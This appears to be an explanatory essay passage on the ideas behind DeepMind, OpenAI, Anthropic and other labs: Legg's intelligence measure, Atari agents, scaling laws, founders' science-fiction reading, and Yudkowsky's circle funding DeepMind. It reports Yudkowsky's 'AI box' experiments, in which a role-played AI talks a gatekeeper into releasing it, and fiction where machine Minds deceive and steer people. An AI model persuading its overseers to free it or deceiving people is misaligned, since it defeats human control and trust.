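Legg continued this work at DeepMind. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the formula into a practical test. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers cannot reliably measure progress towards general intelligence.

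Old video games suit the definition well. An Atari console offers dozens of different environments that were designed without AI in mind, each with a score that can serve as the reward. In February 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error. DeepMind's researchers published an algorithm that learned seven Atari games in December 2013, and their 2015 paper in *Nature* covered 49.

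Their program was a neural network that took in the screen's pixels and estimated how much reward would follow each joystick move. It usually made the move with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one to find out what would happen. It also stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them. The researchers compared this to the way the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays recent events. They used the same design and settings for every game but trained a fresh network on each. The program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

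Some of the same people worked on both the theory and the games. Legg's thesis thanks Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, and Joel Veness, who wrote the 2011 paper with Legg, co-wrote the one in *Nature*. This overlap is better evidence of a link than a resemblance between ideas. Still, DeepMind might well have arrived at Atari without Hutter's theory. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, was decades old, and Legg and Hutter say they took their picture of agent and environment from it. Researchers at the University of Alberta, including Veness, had turned the Atari games into a test for AI.

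Hassabis had his own reasons for choosing Atari and hardly needed a formula to lead him to it. He began his career programming AI for games and then took a doctorate in neuroscience, on memory and imagination. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a Google colleague, he says a problem suitable for AI should have a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise, such as the score in a game.

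Legg's measure may have mattered most in DeepMind's insistence on one algorithm for many games. A company that only wanted attention could have built a champion at a single game, as IBM did with Deep Blue. DeepMind later did the same with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but would score about as badly as Deep Blue on Legg's measure. So the measure didn't determine what DeepMind built, though the company's researchers soon generalised AlphaGo to chess and shogi.

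### The belief in large networks

Sutskever studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, who had kept working on neural networks through long periods when most AI researchers thought they were a dead end. In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students, entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their network had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million images. It got 15 per cent of the test images wrong, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry.

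Sutskever drew a much more general conclusion than the contest required. In a 2014 talk on machine translation, he said that training a very big neural network on a large dataset guaranteed success. Amodei has often recalled Sutskever telling him when they first met that the models "just want to learn". Sutskever meant that researchers should give a network good data and enough room to learn, and otherwise interfere as little as possible. Amodei now runs a rival company and has no obvious reason to credit Sutskever, so his recollection is more believable than most.

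The best-known statement of this outlook is "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published in March 2019. Sutton argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helps for a while, but then a general method that uses more computing power does better. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' cleverness turns out to have held them back. Sutton named two general methods that keep improving with more computing power: search (examining many possibilities) and learning.

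Sutton's essay appeared too late to be the source of OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which was essentially a larger version of its first language model, a month earlier, in February 2019. Amodei says he had set out much the same idea in an internal document in 2017. The essay also supports DeepMind's approach at least as well as OpenAI's, because AlphaGo combined search with learning. Sutton doesn't think that large language models follow his advice. He argued in 2025 that they imitate what people have written, when they should learn from the results of their own actions.

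Amodei began to believe in scaling at Baidu, where his team worked on speech and had a budget of $100 million. The newsletter Big Technology (2025) reports that the team's speech recognition kept improving as they added computing power and data, and that larger models did better. "It had a big impact on me, because I saw these very smooth trends," he recalled. A smooth trend is more useful than one large success to someone planning an investment, because it suggests what the next increase in size will bring. A single success, such as the 2012 contest, might have been a lucky match between a method and a problem.

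### The scaling laws

OpenAI's researchers found similar trends in language. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's *loss*, a number that shows how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. When the model had plenty of data and training time, its loss followed a power law:

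L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant that depends on details such as how the researchers divide text into pieces. The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the loss falls as N grows. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a reduction of about 16 per cent. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only 5 per cent, and halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters. The researchers found similar laws for data and computing power. Changing the shape of the network, such as by making it deeper and narrower, made very little difference.

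Kaplan and colleagues saw a reason to continue despite these steeply diminishing returns, which might have led a cautious company to stop. The trend was reliable, and they suggested that small, steady falls in loss might conceal sudden new abilities, just as smooth overall economic growth conceals the particular inventions behind it. They said that researchers still had to check whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks.

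They also knew that the laws must fail eventually, because language is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Their equations contradicted each other when extended far enough, since the predicted loss fell below what the available data would allow. They estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion pieces of text, give or take a factor of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits to experiments, with slopes that can differ from one setting to another. The laws describe what happened in a certain range, and nobody has yet derived them from a deeper theory that would predict where the range ends.

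Legg defined intelligence without saying how to achieve it. Kaplan and colleagues could predict how far additional computing would reduce a model's prediction error, but prediction error is not a definition of intelligence.

### GPT-3 and DeepMind's slower turn

The founders' belief in scaling helps explain why OpenAI spent so much on GPT-3. Amodei guided the research on scaling laws and led the GPT-3 project, which by Big Technology's account received 50 to 60 per cent of OpenAI's computing power and cost tens of millions of dollars. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. If the power law held, the extra parameters alone would cut the loss by about 30 per cent. That improvement was worth the money only to someone who expected it to bring new abilities, and it did. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it could translate, summarise and write simple computer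 code after seeing a few examples.

The scaling laws paper appeared only four months before the GPT-3 paper, so OpenAI's leaders were probably convinced of its conclusions before it was published. Kaplan and Amodei soon acted on that conviction again at Anthropic, with Jack Clark and Chris Olah, who had commented on drafts of the paper. "We could see the path to the models getting good," Clark told Big Technology about the company's early days.

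DeepMind took longer than OpenAI to commit to language models. According to Mallaby's biography, Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering that used a lot of brute force and little intelligence. In those years they worked on Go, the strategy game *StarCraft* and the shapes of proteins. DeepMind published its first very large language model, Gopher, in December 2021, about a year and a half after GPT-3.

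DeepMind's delay in trying language models seems to owe more to Hassabis's taste for science and games, and to a research culture that prized new ideas over size, than to the founders' theory of intelligence. The founders thought of intelligence as earning rewards, and ordinary text doesn't come with a score, which is probably part of the explanation. But Legg's mathematics also gave him a good reason to try language models early. Solomonoff's theory is about predicting the next symbol in a sequence, which is what a language model does. In 2006 Hutter started a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, on the grounds that a program can only compress text well if it predicts it well, and that the best possible compressor would have to "understand" human knowledge.

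Sutskever also drew on this mathematics. In a 2023 lecture in Berkeley, he used Kolmogorov complexity to explain why a network that learns to predict text also learns other things. A reading list that circulates online under his name includes Legg's thesis, though nobody has confirmed that the list is his.

Once DeepMind's researchers took scaling seriously, they corrected OpenAI's advice on how to do it. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. With ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about five times larger and only twice the data. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers concluded that model and data should grow at about the same rate. They trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, on over four times as much text with the same amount of computing, and it did better on most tests. GPT-3 was therefore much larger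 than it should have been for the amount of text it learned from, though the industry still copied it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces part of the disagreement to how the two groups counted parameters. OpenAI's researchers left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, while DeepMind's included them. These parameters are a large share of the total in small models, so leaving them out changes the estimate of how quickly model size should grow with computing power.

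### Safe Superintelligence and whether scale is enough

If large networks reliably become more capable, superintelligence might arrive before anybody knows how to control it. Sutskever came to see this as the main problem. In 2023 he and Jan Leike took charge of a new OpenAI team for controlling superintelligent systems, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Sutskever left in May 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, the next month. In its founding statement, the founders say that a safe superintelligence is the company's only goal and product, and they promise to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They don't explain there what they would do if they couldn't do both.

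By then Sutskever no longer thought that size was enough. He told a conference in December 2024 that training on ever more text would end because there is only one internet. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and the next five years an age of scaling, and that it was time for research again, now with very large computers. He no longer believed that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

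Sutskever's main complaint was that the models generalise far worse than people do. He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that current models resembled the first, only more so. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person to arrive in roughly five to twenty years.

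This view explains why Sutskever would start a small research company, which would make little sense if the company with the most computing power always won. The view is also convenient for him because he has less computing power than his rivals, just as faith in scaling is convenient for those who have already paid for data centres. He still wants to scale up, though, and Nvidia's 2026 investment is meant to give his company ten times as much computing power.

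Amodei has changed his mind less. Big Technology called him perhaps the purest believer in the scaling laws among the leaders of AI research, and contrasted him with Hassabis and with Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI. Hassabis is sure that today's large models will be part of any future AGI, but he told Manyika that whether scaling alone will get there is "an open empirical question". He wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, so DeepMind works on both scaling and new ideas.

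Hassabis thought that the models still lacked consistency and real creativity. To test for creativity, he suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He also wanted to see a system pose a question as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of the hypothesis, found with the help of AI, but this doesn't pass his test because Bernhard Riemann posed the question himself in 1859.

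Recent progress can't show how far scaling alone would have gone, because the labs no longer rely on it alone. They first train a large network to predict text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many kinds of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems and writing programs, and earns a reward when it succeeds. This second stage resembles Legg and Hutter's account of intelligence, in which an agent seeks reward in a wide range of environments.

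## Science fiction the founders read

Several founders turned to novels for a picture of life with superintelligent machines. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell introduced, Hassabis said that as a teenager he "probably" read too much science fiction. He also read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and mathematics, and biographies of Alan Turing and the physicist Richard Feynman. He said all of these inspired him, so it is hard to know how much the fiction influenced him.

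### The Culture

Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist, comes up more often than any other novelist. Between 1987 and 2012 he published ten books about a civilisation called the Culture. It has no money or laws, and nobody has to work. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the spaceships and artificial worlds where people live, and they produce more than anyone could want. People spend their time on games, parties, travel and study.

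The Minds rule without holding office. They run everything people depend on, and they understand people well enough to usually get their way by persuasion. Citizens can still vote on large questions. When the Culture goes to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, some of those who oppose the war break away, and nobody stops them.

Readers disagree about whether humans in Banks's Culture are free. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects the objections that Banks put into the books. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Horza, who fights for the Idirans, tells a Culture agent that her people are "ruled by your machines" and have reached an evolutionary dead end. Ziller, an outsider in *Look to Windward* (2000), thinks people in the Culture lead such hollow lives that they create false versions of the dangers their ancestors struggled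 to escape. Banks wrote in an essay that humans in the Culture have a status somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites".

Part of the disagreement is about what freedom means. If it means that nobody interferes with you, the Culture's citizens are freer than anyone alive today, since they have no boss, landlord or police force. But some philosophers think that people are free only if nobody *could* interfere with them at will. By that standard the citizens are not free, because they depend on the Minds staying kind.

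The Minds also deceive people when they think it necessary. Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, does much of this work, meddling in less advanced societies to make them gentler. Boucher and McAvan consider this the most revealing part of the series because it lets good people approve of dirty tricks. They concede that Banks clearly preferred the Culture to its enemies, and that characters such as Horza and Ziller end up defeating themselves.

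### What the founders took from Banks

Hassabis has called the Culture series "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". He singles out *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games*, which both appeared before he was thirteen, so he could have read them long before he helped start DeepMind. But the remarks that Boucher and McAvan quote date from 2018 to 2023, when he already ran a famous lab.

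Banks's novels could have given Hassabis a goal, but they don't explain how anyone made the first Minds trustworthy, which is the problem that most worries people who study AI risk. When Hassabis describes his own aim, he talks more about science than about a life of leisure. He told the Stanford audience that he loved physics at school, was fascinated by the nature of time and reality, and wanted AI as a tool because there were too many big questions for one lifetime. That aim could have come from reading physics books instead of Banks.

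Amodei discusses *The Player of Games* (1988) near the end of "Machines of Loving Grace", his essay on how AI could speed up biology. In the novel, the Culture's best game player, Gurgeh, visits the Empire of Azad, which chooses its rulers through a game so complex that people's politics show in how they play. Gurgeh comes to play in the Culture's style and beats the emperor. Amodei uses the story to illustrate his belief that in the real world too, fairness and cooperation are "a winning strategy", even in a contest designed by ruthless people.

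The novel is less encouraging than that. A drone blackmails Gurgeh into making the journey, and the Minds never tell him that they want to bring the empire down. At the end his drone bodyguard, which has been hiding its real powers, reflects a shot meant for him, and the shot kills the emperor. The empire then collapses. The Culture's values win the game, but its secret service gives a good deal of help in bringing down the empire. Banks also decided who would win, so the result isn't evidence about politics. Amodei published the essay in 2024, three years after he helped start Anthropic, and he uses the novel to illustrate a view for which he gives other reasons. We can learn from the essay what kind of future he likes, but very little about why he helped start the company.

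Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015, too late to help explain why he started Facebook's AI lab in 2013. The choice makes him a slightly worse comparison case, because from 2015 he shared at least one favourite with the founders of the other labs. Boucher and McAvan also count Sam Altman among Banks's declared readers, but their evidence is that commentators keep comparing OpenAI's vision with the Culture.

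### Musk's abundance

Musk has tied his predictions to Banks more openly than anyone else. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he said that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Robots would then provide more goods and services than people could consume, and money would be unnecessary. Work would become optional, like growing your own vegetables when you could buy them. The historian Niall Ferguson reports that Musk named Banks as the source of these ideas.

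Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, thinks people need to read science fiction to understand AI but that Banks is a poor guide. He finds the contrast between the charming Culture and its monstrous enemies cartoonish. His deeper complaint is about the assumptions. Banks takes it for granted that AI leads to limitless material abundance and that the machines' priorities match those of a large number of humans and similar species. Ferguson considers both very unlikely. (He also doubts the intergalactic travel and the crowd of alien civilisations, but Musk's forecast doesn't need those.)

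Ferguson is probably right to object to "limitless". AI could make many things cheap, but land, minerals and electricity would stay scarce, and people would still compete for houses with sea views. Banks avoids this problem by having the Culture build its own worlds, which people won't be able to do in the 2030s. The objection doesn't rule out the much weaker claim that AI will make most people far richer, which would still be a very large change.

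Banks's books suggest another problem with Musk's version, which is who would own the machines. The Culture can do without money partly because nobody owns the Minds or the factories. In Musk's forecast, companies, including his own, would own the robots, and a company that owns robots has no obvious reason to stop charging for what they make. His version leaves out the novels' socialism. As Ferguson points out, Banks backed the Scottish Socialist Party, well to the left of Labour.

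### *Ender's Game*

In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), the military takes a gifted boy, Ender Wiggin, to a school in space and trains him to fight an alien species. He thinks his last battles are simulations. After he wins by destroying the aliens' home planet, his teachers tell him that the battles were real and that he has almost exterminated the species.

According to a *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography in the newsletter Millicosm, Hassabis first read *Ender's Game* as a graduate student, shortly before DeepMind. He had wanted to work on AI since his teens, so the novel can't have given him that ambition, but by Mallaby's account it gave him someone to identify with. A LessWrong *Book review* of the same biography describes Hassabis as wanting to be like Ender, the pivotal person when two groups of intelligences meet. Mallaby also connects the novel with Hassabis's plan to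 gather elite scientists in one secluded lab, which was also modeled on the Manhattan Project.

The LessWrong reviewer sees a conflict between being the pivotal person, as Ender is, and Hassabis's wish to be a great scientist, and thinks Hassabis put science first in 2014. He disliked raising money, so he sold DeepMind to Google and gave up a good deal of control. Someone set on being the pivotal person might have kept it. This argument may be a little unfair to the comparison with Ender, since he has no control either, and the adults who run his school deceive him throughout.

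Mallaby relied heavily on conversations with Hassabis, so this account is mostly Hassabis's own recollection. It is still better evidence than a list of favourite books, because it includes a specific plan for a secluded lab that other people heard about. Mallaby says the idea came up periodically in conversation.

### Asimov, Adams and xAI

Musk says he read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* series at age ten. It begins with Hari Seldon, a mathematician who can predict the behaviour of whole societies and foresees the fall of a galactic empire, followed by thirty thousand years of barbarism. Seldon can't prevent the fall, but he can shorten the dark age to a thousand years by setting up a colony, the Foundation, to preserve human knowledge. According to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site that summarised a *Wired* article, Musk concluded that people should act to prolong civilisation, make a dark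 age less likely and shorten it if it comes.

This lesson fits SpaceX, the rocket company Musk founded in 2002 and hopes will settle Mars. A self-sufficient colony that survives a catastrophe on Earth would do roughly what Seldon's colony does. The only evidence that the book came first is Musk's later memory of it, but his account would at least explain why he started such a costly and eccentric company to reach Mars when satellites would have been a safer business. Seldon influenced other readers differently. The economist Paul Krugman, for example, has often said that he went into economics because it was the nearest thing to Seldon's science.

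Musk read Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began as a BBC radio comedy in 1978, when he was twelve or thirteen. In the story, an advanced race builds a computer to find the answer to "life, the universe and everything". After millions of years, it answers "42". Nobody knows what the question was, so they commission a larger computer to find it. That computer is the Earth, which a construction crew demolishes to make way for a bypass a few minutes before the computation finishes. Musk says he learned that the question is often harder than the answer, and that the answer is easy once the question is properly phrased.

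Musk used this idea again in his second AI company, xAI, which he announced in July 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. That November, xAI introduced Grok, a chatbot it said it had modelled on the *Hitchhiker's Guide*. Grok was supposed to suggest questions as well as answer them. The wording is close enough to what Musk remembers learning from Adams that the book is very likely its source.

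Decisions that followed from xAI's goal of understanding the universe are harder to find. The company trained large language models and sold access to a chatbot, much as its rivals did, and it would have needed the same chips and engineers without that goal. Hassabis states nearly the same aim but doesn't trace it to Adams.

Musk argued in 2023 that an AI which cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because people are an interesting part of it. The goal would have mattered if xAI's researchers had trained their models differently because of this argument. The argument is weak, since biologists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments.

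### Altman and *Her*

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system who speaks to him through an earpiece in the voice of Scarlett Johansson. He later finds out that she is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with hundreds of them. In the end, she and the other operating systems leave their human users.

Altman praised the film *Her* in 2023 as prophetic about how people would use AI. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a fast, expressive spoken conversation, he posted "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI in the film, then said that she had refused Altman's request to voice the system and that one of its voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice, but said it had hired a different actress before approaching Johansson and had not meant to imitate her.

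This is one of the better-documented links between fiction and a product, because Altman acted before the launch by making his request to Johansson. But the film is linked only to how the product sounded. Talking assistants such as Apple's Siri were on sale before the film came out, and OpenAI would surely have given ChatGPT a voice anyway. The film came out two years before Altman helped found OpenAI, but nothing connects it to that decision.

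The *Wired* article also lists Dennis Taylor's *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)* among Altman's favourites. In the novel, a dead man's mind continues as a computer program. Taylor published it in 2016, after OpenAI was founded. It relates more to Altman's personal interests than to his company, since he has arranged to be preserved after death in the hope that later technology might restore him.

### Warnings and instructions

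The historian Jill Lepore thinks these men read science fiction badly. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026), she argues that a government of machines owned by corporations is replacing government by consent, and that science-fiction writers had presented nearly every version of this as a nightmare. Better Living Through Beowulf's *Tech Bros Stuck in Sci-Fi Childhood* quotes her view that Silicon Valley treats science fiction as technical writing, a sort of assembly manual, rather than as literature or "a set of cautionary tales".

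Musk's reading of Adams is one of her main examples. In a 2021 essay, reprinted as Deccan Herald's *Elon Musk is building a sci-fi world*, she points to a passage about the great days of the old galactic empire, when many men became extremely rich and no one was really poor, "at least, no one worth speaking of". She reads the whole series as a very funny attack on economic inequality. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Elon Musk Is Getting Wrong About the Future*, she later asked how anyone could base a vision of the future on a satire of it.

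Beckerman (2026), who reviewed her book for *The Atlantic*, applies the argument to Asimov. Musk tends to remember *Foundation* as a story of individual genius, but Seldon dies early, and his plan works because later generations follow and sometimes correct it. Beckerman also cites "Franchise" (1955), in which a computer makes ordinary voting unnecessary. Altman told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI president might be a good idea, because it could talk to everybody on earth and optimise for what they collectively wanted.

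The novelist Charles Stross had made a similar complaint in *Scientific American* in December 2023, writing that billionaires had mistaken dystopian novels for instruction manuals. He repeated a well-known joke about a company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

In *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, an interview in Scientific American, Lepore recounts an older argument by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang was responding to Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paper clips and destroys humanity in the process. He argued that the modern corporation already pursues a single goal without pity or remorse. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026) quotes him as writing that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

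Lepore says that technology leaders miss the warnings in fiction, whereas Chiang says that they invented a frightening machine by looking at their own companies. Chiang may well be right about where the fear came from, but this doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Lepore adds that there is no particular reason to expect real robots to behave like this, apart from the significant one that the people programming them run corporations that do.

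Lepore's argument fits Adams up to a point. He was making fun of people who expect a computer to tell them the meaning of life, and a company with xAI's goal looks a lot like one of his jokes. But Musk's lesson does come from Adams, whose computer answers "42" and tells its makers that they never knew what the question was.

The robots in Asimov's stories have three laws, which in order of priority require them not to harm people, to obey orders and to protect themselves. Many of the stories are about how these laws go wrong, so a founder who thought a short list of rules would make AI safe would have misread him badly. But neither Lepore nor Beckerman gives an example of a founder who did this. Beckerman also doesn't show that Altman had read "Franchise", so the story's similarity to his remark to Rogan could be a coincidence. *Foundation* is a weaker example of misreading, because Asimov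 treats Seldon's plan as a good one, and the plan's purpose is to shorten a dark age, as Musk wants to do, whatever he misses about institutions.

Lepore's complaint is about dystopias, and it fits Banks worst. He gave his characters serious objections to the Culture, but he meant it as a good society, and a reader who wants to live there has understood him. Musk and others leave out his politics, which is selective reading of a utopia. *Ender's Game* would have been a better example for her. Its hero is a clever boy who believes he is playing a game and learns afterwards that he has destroyed a species, so he is an odd character for someone building superintelligence to identify with.

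Lepore also says the founders read too narrowly. She suggests Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin and Chiang in place of what she calls libertarian writers of the 1950s. That description fits Robert Heinlein better than Asimov, whom The Guardian calls a staunch leftwinger, and it doesn't fit Banks at all.

Several founders took the warnings about AI seriously. Musk has said for years that AI could be catastrophic, and OpenAI's founders were already worried in 2015. They understood the danger and built the technology anyway, so misreading science fiction can't explain their decision.

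Ian Campbell, a scholar of science fiction, argues in *Summer 2026*, an editorial for the journal *SFRA Review*, that technology leaders miss the genre's points about power and corruption so consistently that they must be misreading it on purpose (Campbell, 2026). Public remarks aren't enough to show whether he is right. If he is, the novels probably had very little influence, because the leaders already knew what they wanted and used the stories to make it look attractive.

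### Names and goals

Many of the borrowings that people cite are only names. Grok takes its name from Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961), about a human raised by Martians who comes to Earth. In the novel's Martian language, to "grok" something is to understand it so completely that you become part of it. Programmers had used the word as slang for decades, so Musk could have picked it up without reading Heinlein. SpaceX lands rockets on barges called *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after two spaceships in Banks's Culture novels. Musk's family office, Excession, is named after another Culture novel, and Futurism reports that he plans to call the first SpaceX ship to Mars *Heart of Gold*, after one of Adams's spaceships.

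In Banks's Culture novels, citizens can have a "neural lace", a mesh in the brain that connects them to machines. Musk was using the term in 2016, around the time he started Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to build a similar device. But researchers had put experimental implants in patients' brains years before, so the idea may have come from medicine, and Banks may have supplied the word and some of Musk's enthusiasm.

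A claim that science fiction shaped a founder's goal is more convincing if the founder gave something up for that goal. The claim is stronger for Musk's Mars plan than for xAI's interest in the universe, because he spent a great deal of money on rockets, while xAI would have been much the same chatbot company under another slogan. Hassabis has worked on AI for most of his career, but chess, neuroscience and physics also led him to it.

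Boucher and McAvan think that Banks gives technology leaders a respectable picture of the future to point to when they have to justify disruption in the present, though they don't claim that his novels determined what the labs built. A founder who says "like the Culture" can skip a long explanation of why people would be happy without jobs or much power over the machines. In 2017, the journalist Timothy Cross called the series "a reassuring tonic" for self-doubting tech lords. If the novels do reassure Hassabis, they do so only partly, since he told the Stanford audience that he still worries about a race to the bottom among the labs.

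## Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and DeepMind's first investors

DeepMind's first money came through a small group of people who expected superintelligent machines within their lifetimes and argued about them online. Most were *transhumanists*, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind.

### The mailing lists

In the 1990s many transhumanists met on an email list called Extropians, where they discussed freezing the dead, digital money and Vinge's singularity. Nick Bostrom posted there before he was well known. Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first bitcoin payment, also posted there. In a 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky, Finney said he had first come across the singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters come out of suspended animation to find everybody else gone.

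In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 17-year-old, announced two new web pages to the list. In the first, "Staring Into the Singularity", he tried to convey how incomprehensible a mind more intelligent than any human would be. The page also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*).

The second page set out what he called Algernon's Law, that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The idea is that if a small change made people cleverer without any drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. Vinge had guessed that improving people would be easier than building AI. Yudkowsky's law suggests that the improvement would have drawbacks, though his page still included a practical guide to attempting it.

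Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the technologies and resources needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. He also considered starting an AI industry for the purpose. In July 2000 he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and he added a note to the plan that the industry might turn out to be unnecessary.

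The institute has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, and it now wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves alignment. But MIRI says on its history page that its founders wanted to accelerate progress towards AI more intelligent than people, and the emails from the 1990s support this.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky later explained that he had expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and do it. On that assumption, hurrying made sense, because every year of delay meant another year of disease and death.

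Yudkowsky came to think that intelligence helps a machine achieve its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. A chess program, for example, still tries to win as it gets stronger. If designers gave a superintelligence a goal that left out something people need, it would pursue the goal anyway and use whatever land, energy and raw materials helped. He concluded that such a machine would kill people, even if nobody intended harm, unless someone first solved a hard technical problem. Bostrom later developed the same argument in *Superintelligence*.

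Good's idea of an intelligence explosion made the problem more urgent. Around 2006 Yudkowsky pointed out that people can learn, and even learn how to learn, but have never redesigned their own brains. An AI might be able to rewrite itself, so its makers could have very little time to notice a mistake.

MIRI dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to between 2000 and 2003. His activities on SL4, a mailing list he ran for people already used to the idea of the singularity, narrow this down a little. In March 2002 he held his first "AI box" experiment, in which he played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper, by text, to let him out. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he succeeded with Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July.

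We can learn very little about real machines from these experiments. Yudkowsky had only two volunteers, both from his own circle, and he kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check what persuaded them. But the experiments do show that by March 2002 he was worried about an AI escaping, which suggests he no longer believed that any superintelligence would be kind.

From 2006 he wrote a long series of blog posts about reasoning, morality and AI, which led to the community blog LessWrong. By then he was recruiting people to work on the danger. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Metz, a *New York Times* reporter, is amazed that Yudkowsky set out to create a community around the dangers of AGI and succeeded. His correspondent asks why Kurzweil had no comparable effect, when his books seem better suited to founding a sort of technological religion. One likely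 reason is that Yudkowsky gave his readers a problem to solve before AGI arrived, while Kurzweil's readers could wait for the date he predicted.

### Legg and Hassabis

Legg knew this circle long before he knew Hassabis. Around 2000 he worked in New York for Webmind, an AI start-up run by Ben Goertzel, who later became the Singularity Institute's director of research. Legg suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title. In 2008 the institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his research.

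Shane Legg met Hassabis at University College London, where both were studying the brain. At a lecture in 2009, they bonded over a shared concern about the danger of superintelligence, which few of their colleagues would probably have taken seriously. They started DeepMind the next year.

The Millicosm *Book review* of Mallaby's biography describes Legg as Hassabis's link to Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis himself was "never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis had his own reasons for thinking that AI was possible. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in a 2026 interview that Hassabis became convinced in his late teens, when he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and concluded that computers would one day be able to do whatever a brain can. Legg's friends mostly gave him access to people with money.

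### The 2010 Singularity Summit

The Singularity Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, partly with money from Peter Thiel, who was also an early donor to the institute. Thiel had co-founded PayPal, made the first outside investment in Facebook and set up a venture capital firm, Founders Fund.

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. According to a feature on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website, Hassabis, then 34, was nervous and stalled before the word "AGI" as he told the audience he would discuss approaches to building it.

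Accounts of how he met Thiel differ:

- The Millicosm review says that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and that Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to Thiel.
- Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that "we introduced" Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference that the institute organised.
- A passage on LittleSis, a website that tracks powerful people, says that Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and won his backing, and mentions no introduction.
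- In the version that Business Insider relays from *The New York Times*, Hassabis won Thiel over with a remark about chess. He said that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to hear a pitch from all three founders the next day.

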